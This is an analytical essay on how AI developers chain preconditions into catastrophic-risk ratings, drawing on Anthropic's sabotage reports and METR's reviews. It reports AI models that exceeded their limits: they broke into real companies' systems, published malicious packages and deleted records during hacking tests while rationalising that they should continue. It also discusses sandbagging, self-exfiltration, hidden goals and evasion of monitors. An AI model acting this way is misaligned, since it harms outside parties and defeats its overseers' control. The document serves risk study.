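Substitution is also a poor argument for relaxing security around the newest models. A developer's most capable system is by definition ahead of what is freely available, and an internal system such as Model 2 has no public version. Theft of these models would do the most additional harm in the months before others catch up. A developer that cites open models as a reason for a low rating should name the model and show test results for the particular harm, since a general impression that open models are "close" could be months out of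 date or wrong about the hardest step.

### What a thief would do with the weights

There is a reasonable case for applying a further discount after a theft. A thief who has spent millions of dollars to get a model has good reasons to keep it private. Publishing it would give away the advantage, reveal the theft, and help the developer find out how it happened. A state that published the model would also risk having it used against it.

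Running the model takes expensive hardware. Anthropic describes its weights as files of several terabytes, and the best AI chips have roughly 0.2 to 0.3 terabytes of memory each, so even a two-terabyte model would need about seven to ten chips just to hold it. Few people own that much hardware, but cloud companies rent it by the hour, and a group that could afford a laboratory could probably afford the rent. The hardware requirement should therefore lower the risk estimate a lot for an individual with no money, but only a little for an organised group. It should lower the estimate less if someone compresses the model to run on fewer chips, though compression usually makes the model less capable.

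Most thieves would also have aims other than mass killing. A rival company would want to improve its products, and criminals might demand a ransom or sell the model. But criminals who sell the model to anyone may not know or care what the buyer plans to do with it.

Each of these discounts applies to some harms and not to others:

| Reason for a discount | A small group makes a biological weapon | A state uses the model for cyber attacks |
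|---|---|---|
| The thief keeps the weights private | Large, because the group never gets a copy | None, because the thief is the user |
| The model needs costly hardware | Large for a poor individual, small for a funded group | Almost none |
| The thief has other aims | Large for most thieves | None, if cyber attacks were the aim |

An argument that is sound for weapons can therefore fail for cyber attacks, even though the theft is the same. Anthropic's risk reports do not rate cyber attacks as a separate category, so their low ratings shouldn't reassure a reader who is mainly worried about a state using stolen weights for cyber attacks.

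For small-group weapons, the chance that a stolen copy becomes public can decide the rating. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights in a year, the stolen copy has a 1% chance of becoming public, and a public copy has a 2% chance of leading to a successful attack within the year. The combined chance is about 1 in 17,000, which counts as "very low" on the invented scale. If the stolen copy instead has a 5% chance of becoming public, the combined chance is about 1 in 3,300, which counts as "low".

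The 30% estimate for theft can be too low by a factor of at most about three, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The estimate for spread could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because there are so few cases to learn from. Even if an assessor accepts that a thief would want to keep the weights secret, they still have to estimate how likely the thief is to succeed, since other states may try to steal the copy and the people who look after it have insider access.

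## Scenarios that require a misaligned model

In some scenarios, a model working inside an AI company or a government tampers with research, code or decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. No thief, malicious insider or other person has to intend harm, but the model has to be misaligned, at least in the situation where it acts. Anthropic has assessed such scenarios four times since 2025, and each rating has depended partly on evidence that the model probably isn't misaligned.

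| Assessment | Models it focuses on | Pathways | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 8 | Low |

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for rules that Anthropic expected to apply to later models. The work took six months and required information from hundreds of people, as Bowman explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The argument rested on three general claims:

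- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Only the claim about goals concerns the precondition. The claims about reliability and concealment are reasons to expect less harm even if the model did have dangerous goals. They also make the evidence about goals more trustworthy, because a model that can't hide its aims would probably have revealed them in testing.

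Anthropic (2025) said this evidence was strongly reassuring about sabotage that requires long and careful execution, but less so about single harmful acts. Anthropic gave no numerical probability because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which also drew on unpublished evidence, agreed that the risk was low. METR's main doubt was that Opus 4 might move towards a harmful act without writing down any reasoning about it, and that the tests in Anthropic's report might not reveal this. METR called such behaviour "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, considered it unlikely, and thought the model too limited for it to create a significant risk.

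### The eight pathways

Anthropic's February report uses "sabotage" to mean a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. None of the report's eight pathways is itself a catastrophe, so each would need at least one more step after the sabotage to lead to one. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more.

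For each pathway, Anthropic rates how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex the hardest action would be, and how much reassurance each mitigating factor gives. One of these factors, "lack of propensity", means evidence that the model isn't inclined to behave this way.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
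| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments or systems | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
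| Running inside the company without permission or safeguards | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other large AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Lack of propensity is the only factor that Anthropic rates as strong on any pathway, and it never rates monitoring higher than lack of propensity. For some pathways, it adds other factors of moderate strength. For example, ordinary security tools help against hidden weaknesses in code, and governments give models less freedom than Anthropic does.

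The frequency column largely explains the differences in the propensity column. Suppose testers and monitors have a 2% chance of noticing any one harmful action (the figures in this and later worked examples are invented). They would have a 98% chance of noticing at least one action if the model has to act 200 times, but only a 6% chance if it has to act three times. A model that misbehaves hundreds of times in different settings would also need a fairly consistent goal, and Anthropic's tests are best at finding such goals.

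A few harmful acts could come from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 very probably has no consistent dangerous goals, but it can't test every situation, so it accepts that the model may misbehave in rare, untested circumstances. For pathways that need only a few harmful acts, Anthropic therefore relies more on the pathways being hard to carry out. A model that attempted something complex would probably make visible mistakes, and a handful of clear detections could lead the company to restrict or withdraw it.

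Of the scenarios in the table, an unauthorised copy of the model running inside the company has the least support. Anthropic rates lack of propensity as only moderate for this scenario. It rates monitoring as weak, partly because one successful launch could have serious consequences.

### METR's doubts about the February rating

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a separate version of this assessment, nearly identical to the one in the February report. METR agreed with the "very low" rating but had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

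METR disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment tests and the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. METR thought a model that recognises a test might behave better in it, and that Anthropic had not analysed this effect in enough depth. The tests had also missed minor misbehaviour, which suggested to METR that other kinds might remain undetected. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do much more on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR did not expect to detect a dangerous new ability reliably.

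METR marked its view as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It found significant problems with the analysis of three pathways: doing safety research badly, corrupting training data, and distorting government decisions. These are the only three pathways for which Anthropic calls lack of propensity a strong factor. One would expect this match if the evidence about propensity were weaker than Anthropic thought, though it may be a coincidence.

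METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against a model that misbehaves often and clumsily, but little evidence against one that waits, which would produce the same record. Anthropic accepts that a model could decide it must avoid being caught and do nothing noticeable for months, but thinks this is very unlikely at present because earlier failures should have given some warning.

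METR was more critical of a neighbouring part of the February report, which argues that Opus 4.6 poses very little risk through automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the section does not adequately support its rating, partly because of the small sample and framing of a staff survey. The review criticises the argument for the rating but does not conclude that the rating is false.

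### Attempt and success

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, divides the chain into two steps. To cause harm, the model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Evidence about alignment informs the estimate of how likely an attempt is, and evidence about monitoring and security informs the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed. Keeping the two estimates separate is useful because the chance of success is conditional on an attempt, so readers can use it to judge how well protected the company would be if it had misjudged the model's character.

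Although Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", both estimates draw on the same tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests understated the model's ability, both estimates would be too low, because a hidden inclination would be more likely to have escaped notice and an attempt would be more likely to succeed.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the risk higher than before. The model was much more capable, and staff let it work with less supervision. Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than usual. It admitted errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought were not dangerous at this level of capability but would be unacceptable for stronger models.

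The ratings in the two reports cover slightly different risks because the scope changed. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations. The April update excludes "honest mistakes", though it still counts harm that a misaligned action causes as a side effect. It also leaves out the two pathways through outside organisations, because few customers had access to Mythos Preview.

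### The August argument

In August, Anthropic set out the whole argument more formally. It treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation by the model, which can include reasoning that never appears in the text. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

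The argument then sorts misalignment in two ways. It is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists, and "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs. For misalignment that arises by accident and works through the eight pathways:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each term is the product of the three factors that head the columns below.

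| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the probability | Low |

Eight claims support these entries and extend the argument to the remaining risk. thezvi quotes them, and they amount to the following:

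1. **The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.** In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they were doing.
2. **Expected harm from known misalignment is low.** The bad behaviour that Anthropic has seen looks like excessive effort to finish an assigned task.
3. **Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.** Similar earlier models showed no sign of it, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave were not subtle about it.
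4. **Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low.** The reasons resemble those for Claim 3, but Anthropic is less confident because rare behaviour is easier to miss.
5. **Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated.** A model would probably need several attempts, and Anthropic expects to notice one and respond.
6. **Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated.** Anthropic makes this claim with little confidence and relies more on Claim 3.
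7. **The threat modelling is sufficient.** Anthropic looked for other pathways and believes that the eight represent the risk well enough.
8. **Risk from engineered misalignment is low.** Deliberately building a dangerous hidden behaviour into a model would be difficult, and few people would have a reason to do it.

Many of the other claims depend on Claim 1. Anthropic repeatedly argues that because it looked for some kind of misalignment and found none, that kind is probably absent. This reasoning is good only if the misalignment would have left visible signs. A misaligned model with strong covert capabilities could have passed the tests behind Claims 3 and 4, and could defeat the monitoring behind Claims 5 and 6.

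The evidence for Claim 1 has the same weakness, because it comes mostly from tests, where a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them. Anthropic says it is concerned that it may have misjudged these capabilities. METR had made a related criticism in its review of the Opus 4.6 assessment, noting that Anthropic had not used its strongest methods, such as special training, to test how well the model could conceal its behaviour.

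Some outside evidence supports the claim. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic defeated some of its monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) concluded that current models would find this very hard.

### Misalignment that has already escaped detection

thezvi disagrees with Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, it has already escaped the training checks, the tests and the monitoring of internal use. The same people and tools would then have to stop the harm, so there is little reason to expect that they would.

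The objection is about which misaligned models remain after testing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. Suppose also that nine in ten misaligned models are clumsy. Tests catch 99% of these, and monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm from any that got through. The other tenth have strong covert capabilities. Tests catch only 20% of them, and monitoring would prevent only 20% of their harm.

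| | Before testing | After tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | about 0.5% |
| If it is misaligned, chance that it has strong covert capabilities | 10% | about 90% |
| If it is misaligned, share of harm that monitoring prevents | 83% | about 27% |

The clean result lowers the probability of misalignment about tenfold, but any misalignment that remains is mostly the kind that monitoring handles badly. An assessor who multiplied the new 0.5% by the old unmitigated share of 17% would get about 1 in 1,300. The correct product is about 1 in 290, more than four times as high.

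Anthropic has partly allowed for this, because "somewhat likely" is a weak claim. If it means that monitoring would prevent 60% of the harm, 40% remains, so the harm would be only 2.5 times as large if monitoring prevented nothing. An error in Claim 3 could matter much more, since the evidence is hardly enough to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of hidden misalignment from a 1 in 50 chance. Because the report also states no level for the expected harm, nearly all the reassurance about pervasive misalignment comes from the estimate of its probability.

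### Links between the other terms

Context-dependent misalignment can look very safe if an assessor treats the situations that trigger it as unrelated to the opportunities for serious harm. Anthropic makes this sort of argument in its April update, saying that the unusual situations that trigger bad behaviour would rarely also be good opportunities for serious harm, although it accepts that they could be.

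thezvi points out that the opportunity may itself be the trigger. A model might behave well until it is confident that it isn't in a test, or until it has enough influence to gain a lot from misbehaving. Suppose a model has a billion interactions a year. One in a million sets off bad behaviour, and one in 100,000 offers a chance to do serious harm. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once a century. If one opportunity in 1,000 sets off the bad behaviour, they will coincide ten times a year. The overall rate of bad behaviour could still be one in a million, so a test that measured only that rate would not reveal the difference.

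Rare misalignment might also become common after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misaligned behaviour could spread from one running copy of a model to others, and identifies the Mythos assessment as the only company report to discuss this explicitly. The February report does, however, contain a short argument that many copies could not share a complex plan for days without a person or a monitor noticing. If that is wrong, the separate terms in the August formula are linked, because context-dependent misalignment could become pervasive after the tests for pervasive misalignment were over.

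Claim 5 also depends on a chain of preconditions. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors are running, that somebody would notice at least one, and that the company would then stop the harm. If each of these is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that the harm is mitigated is 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. The full chain can therefore be unlikely even when each step is likely, and overlooking this would understate the risk here.

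An incident inside Anthropic shows how the monitoring step can fail. According to rud.is, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster while no monitor was covering its work. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, the deletion was an honest mistake and outside the scope of the assessment.

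The extra risk outside the formula depends on Claims 7 and 8. thezvi compares the eight pathways to exam questions the company has already seen. Anthropic designed its protections with these pathways in mind, so good protection against them is weak evidence of protection against a pathway nobody expected. On engineered misalignment, Anthropic reasons that few people would want a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could deliberately train a flaw into a model for a limited purpose, and the flaw could do far more damage than they intended.

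### Why the rating became "low"

Anthropic said its argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because recent incidents in which models attacked real computer systems had made it less certain. It also acknowledged that models' abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as they grow. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying that, for Model 2, Anthropic is "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in the models' abilities.

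It is sensible to raise a risk rating because the argument behind it might be wrong. Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 500. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,100, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

thezvi agrees that the rating had to be at least "low", and would lean towards "medium", while still thinking a catastrophe in the near term unlikely. He also finds "very low" hard to reconcile with Claim 8. The total includes the risk from engineered misalignment, so if that part alone is "low", the total can't be lower. Anthropic's statement may refer only to the covered risk, but a reader could easily take it for the whole.

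When Anthropic published the August argument, nobody outside the company had formally reviewed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but had not.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents behind the change involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. thezvi thinks most of the damage, including some to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect of what the models were trying to do.

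That breach prompted Anthropic to search its records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. As usual in such tests, the safeguards that block hacking were off.

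| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
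| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Anthropic first described the three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that description and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It found two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly.

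Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of its work with clearer signs that the targets were real, it behaved almost the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case. In late July it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, after removing the normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. According to rud.is, ten runs led to 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a publicly shared software project. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when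 it published its August report.

### Which preconditions the incidents bear on

The incidents are most relevant to known misalignment. They show that models will sometimes harm real people's systems to complete a task, so an assessor can no longer treat this as a remote possibility. They also weaken Claim 2, that such behaviour does little expected harm. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failures can be.

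The incidents provide much less evidence about hidden goals. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own four cases pursued any goal beyond finishing the exercise, coordinated with other copies, or tried to hide their actions. The incidents therefore don't show that misalignment is pervasive or that Claim 1 is false. But they weaken one source of support for Claim 1, because Mythos 5's written reasoning was a poor guide to how it would act. Some tests of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements did not match its internal state.

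All the rates of harmful behaviour come from models that were following instructions to attack something, without safeguards and with a working internet connection. An assessor therefore can't use 80%, or ten runs in 122, as the chance of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic believes its current safeguards would have stopped these attacks. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, though one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

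None of the eight pathways covers an attack on an unrelated outside company. In February, Anthropic had listed events that would call its rating into question, including an "egregiously misaligned action" by a model that had already passed an alignment audit. The action also had to raise the risk on one of the pathways, so the Mythos 5 attack may not strictly have counted. This counts against Claim 7, because a serious kind of misbehaviour appeared outside the pathways first.

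The incidents are also evidence about whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, which is fairly good evidence that such attacks were rare. But Anthropic searched only after the breach at Hugging Face, and its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the periods when the incidents occurred.

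In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August, after it had rated the model's risk as very low in February and METR had agreed in March. The incident happened during a test of an unfinished model, so METR's statement that public use had brought no major incident was still accurate. But Anthropic's case for each new model relies partly on having seen no warning signs in earlier ones, and it missed this warning sign for about seven months.

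## Turning the chain into a rating and reviewing it

Any rating can rest on a poor estimate or leave out something important. Anthropic's February sabotage rating, for example, did not account for the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can allow for such flaws only if the assessor publishes more than a one-word rating such as "low".

### What to publish

After working through the chain, an assessor should be able to state:

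1. the harm, who or what would cause it, and the period that the estimate covers
2. the unconditional risk and, next to it, the conditional risk for the most important preconditions
3. every scope exclusion, with a reason and a rough figure for the risk it leaves out
4. how severe the harm would be
5. how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how high the risk would be in that case
6. how much of the risk is marginal
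7. what would reopen the rating, and the date of the next review

The conditional figure lets readers replace an estimate they don't trust. In the example of stolen weights, the assessor would report a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 1 in 250 if a criminal group already has the weights. A reader who thinks the chance of theft is 20%, not the assessor's 5%, can work out a risk of 1 in 1,250. A chain with six preconditions has 63 possible conditional figures, one for each combination a reader might assume, so the assessor has to choose which to report. The most useful ones are for preconditions that the developer controls, such as security, and those whose probability is hard to estimate.

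Assessors should estimate how much of the risk each exclusion leaves out, because "state hackers are out of scope" could leave out almost none of it or most of it. If they can't give even a rough figure, the exclusion should be part of the rating wherever the rating appears, as in "low, excluding theft by states".

### How software security labels its scores

Software security already has a convention of this kind. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, asks for every score to carry letters showing what went into it. A CVSS-B score describes the flaw alone. Adding a T shows that the score also reflects current threats, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and adding an E shows that it reflects the user's own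 systems and protections. FIRST warns that the B score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

If nobody supplies information about threats or protections, the calculation uses the values that give the highest severity, so the score falls only when someone enters a reason to lower it. An AI assessor could likewise start from the conditional risk and lower it only for preconditions they have evidence about. However, worst-case assumptions produce many high scores, and a user who sees mostly high scores can't tell what to fix first. FIRST acknowledges the concern that many base scores are too high.

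FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also has rules for preconditions. The analyst assumes that the target has whatever settings the attack needs, but the score falls if the attacker needs an account on the system beforehand. This part of the score doesn't cover how the attacker would get the account, so a login that criminals can buy cheaply could lower the score as much as one they could hardly ever get.

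This can mislead when a second flaw supplies the access. Suppose one flaw gives any visitor to a website an ordinary user's account, and another lets any user take over the server. The first flaw does little damage by itself and the second needs an account, so neither gets the top score. But an attacker who starts with no access can use both to take over the server. The user guide includes guidance on attacks that chain flaws, and the analyst needs to rate the combination as well as each flaw. An AI company could make the same mistake if one team accepted a model's dangerous knowledge because filters block it, while another team accepted a gap in the filters because the gap looked harmless.

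The size of the CVSS discount can't be read as a probability. FIRST built the scale by asking experts which of two sets of flaws was more severe, then ranking the sets with a method used for chess players. A flaw that scores 8 is therefore not twice as risky as one that scores 4, and multiplying scores along a chain would make no sense.

### Weighting by severity

How much attention a risk deserves depends on its potential damage as well as its probability. In February, Anthropic made novel chemical and biological weapons a priority threat even though it judged the whole sequence of plausible steps "highly unlikely", partly because the damage could far exceed that of Covid-19.

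Its other reasons were that robust defences against such weapons are hard to build and that rare catastrophes give little early warning. Both matter because they affect what happens if the rating is wrong. A developer that underestimates a common harm will soon see cases and can correct the mistake, but with a novel weapon it might have no clear evidence until the catastrophe happens.

Invented figures show how severity can reverse the order of two risks:

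| | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 50 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 500 |

The novel weapon is a hundred times less likely, but its expected harm is fifty times greater. On the invented scale, which uses probability alone, the known weapon would be "low" and the novel one "very low", so a developer that followed the ratings would concentrate on the weapon with the smaller expected harm. Anthropic's February ratings are in the opposite order, with "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons and "very low but not negligible" for known ones. Weighting by severity would produce this order, although the uncertainty might also explain it. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the probability and the severity separately.

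The 2023 paper *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the higher the stakes, the lower the probability that deserves attention. It considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could get almost any activity banned by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection for a single chain whose probability really is one in a billion.

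### When the argument itself may be wrong

A figure that small raises a different problem. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their answer assumes that their argument is sound. The reader also needs to count the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

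Suppose a report estimates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

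A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Even then, many flawed papers would never be retracted. A flaw can be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

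Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the chance of creating a particle that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument for that figure had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

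Two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a flaw in the case for this accelerator's safety after the accelerator had been running for five years. The case relied on the fact that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions and the Earth is still here. But if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw did not change the conclusion that the accelerator was safe.

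The main objection to the formula is that somebody has to estimate the risk if the argument fails, and that estimate can determine the result. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 increases the total from one in a million to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues agree that this estimate is the hardest part, writing that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

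Ord and colleagues respond by working backwards from the risk people would accept. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. A reader then only has to judge whether there is a good case for a figure that low, and Ord's group thought nobody had made one.

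An AI assessor often has a better starting point, because the conditional risk is the risk that follows if a particular claim fails. For example, if a low rating relies on the claim that a model can't evade monitoring, the conditional risk is the risk from a model that can evade it. The assessor still has to estimate that risk, but for a definite situation. Anthropic used similar reasoning, without the numbers, when it changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

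Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Correcting for this uncertainty therefore makes a negligible difference to a risk of 10% but may be decisive for a tiny one. As an extreme case, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify using that number as the actual risk.

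A chained AI risk comes with a description of how the harm could happen, unlike a harm that merely can't be ruled out. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so a critic might also object that the formula would justify worrying about dropped pencils. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

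The best remedy is a second argument that would still hold if the first failed. For example, Mangano and a colleague argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, and then used observations of dense stars to show that even stable ones would be harmless. An AI developer could similarly argue that its model isn't capable of serious sabotage, and that its monitoring would stop a model that was. The second argument adds much less if both rely on the same tests.

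### What should reopen a rating

Risk-management standards usually require continuing review, though Ziosi and colleagues leave that out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable. For its February rating on known weapons, Anthropic listed the changes it watches for. They include:

- a change in how long an attacker would need access to a model, or in the number of possible attackers
- leaked login details from customers who are exempt from the biological filters
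- signs that a jailbreak is worth more on the black market than the company's bug bounty pays
- filters that block a test prompt on one cloud service but not on another

These are good triggers because each corresponds to an assumption behind the rating. But Anthropic did not find the unfiltered contractor traffic through this list, even though that traffic was already under way. A list of triggers covers only the changes that somebody has thought of. With a fixed review date, the assessor looks again even when no trigger has occurred, and Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

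Incidents that do no serious harm should also trigger a review of a rating. Nuclear regulators have a method for deciding how much such incidents matter. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyse them with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

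The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. If a plant loses its outside electricity supply, for example, analysts set the probability of that event to 100% in the plant's risk model, because it has happened. They also enter any equipment that was broken at the time. The model then gives the conditional probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

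An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. An event at 1 in 1,000 or higher is "significant", and the NRC reports it to Congress. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and its emergency generators started. The result was 1 in 250,000. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the problems included damage to the reactor vessel's lid and a drain that debris could have blocked, and the result was about 1 in 170. Neither event damaged a core, but by this measure the second was about 1,500 times as serious.

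A simple count of incidents would hide how much they differ in risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, they may find that it could not have worked since the previous test. If another generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month, they assess those days with both out of action. The NRC's separate process for grading inspection findings normally considers one deficiency at a time, so it can miss such combinations.

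An AI developer could ask the same question about its own incidents. For the contractor traffic, it would estimate the chance of a catastrophe given that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access for eleven months, whether or not anyone misused it. The estimate would be much rougher than the NRC's, because the NRC has a detailed model of every plant, long records of equipment failures, and rules requiring plants to report certain events. Even a rough figure would help a company decide which incidents deserve the most work, and would stop it from treating "no harm occurred" as the whole result.

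### A worked review

Suppose a developer has rated the risk that a criminal group uses its model in an attack that kills 10,000 people (all the figures are invented). The chain has three steps. There is a 5% chance in a year that a group gets hold of an account exempt from the filters, a 20% chance that it then makes a serious attempt, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is 0.1% a year, at the very top of "low" on the invented scale. A reviewer makes the following changes:

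| Change | Risk in a year | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Success at the last step rises from 10% to 30% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
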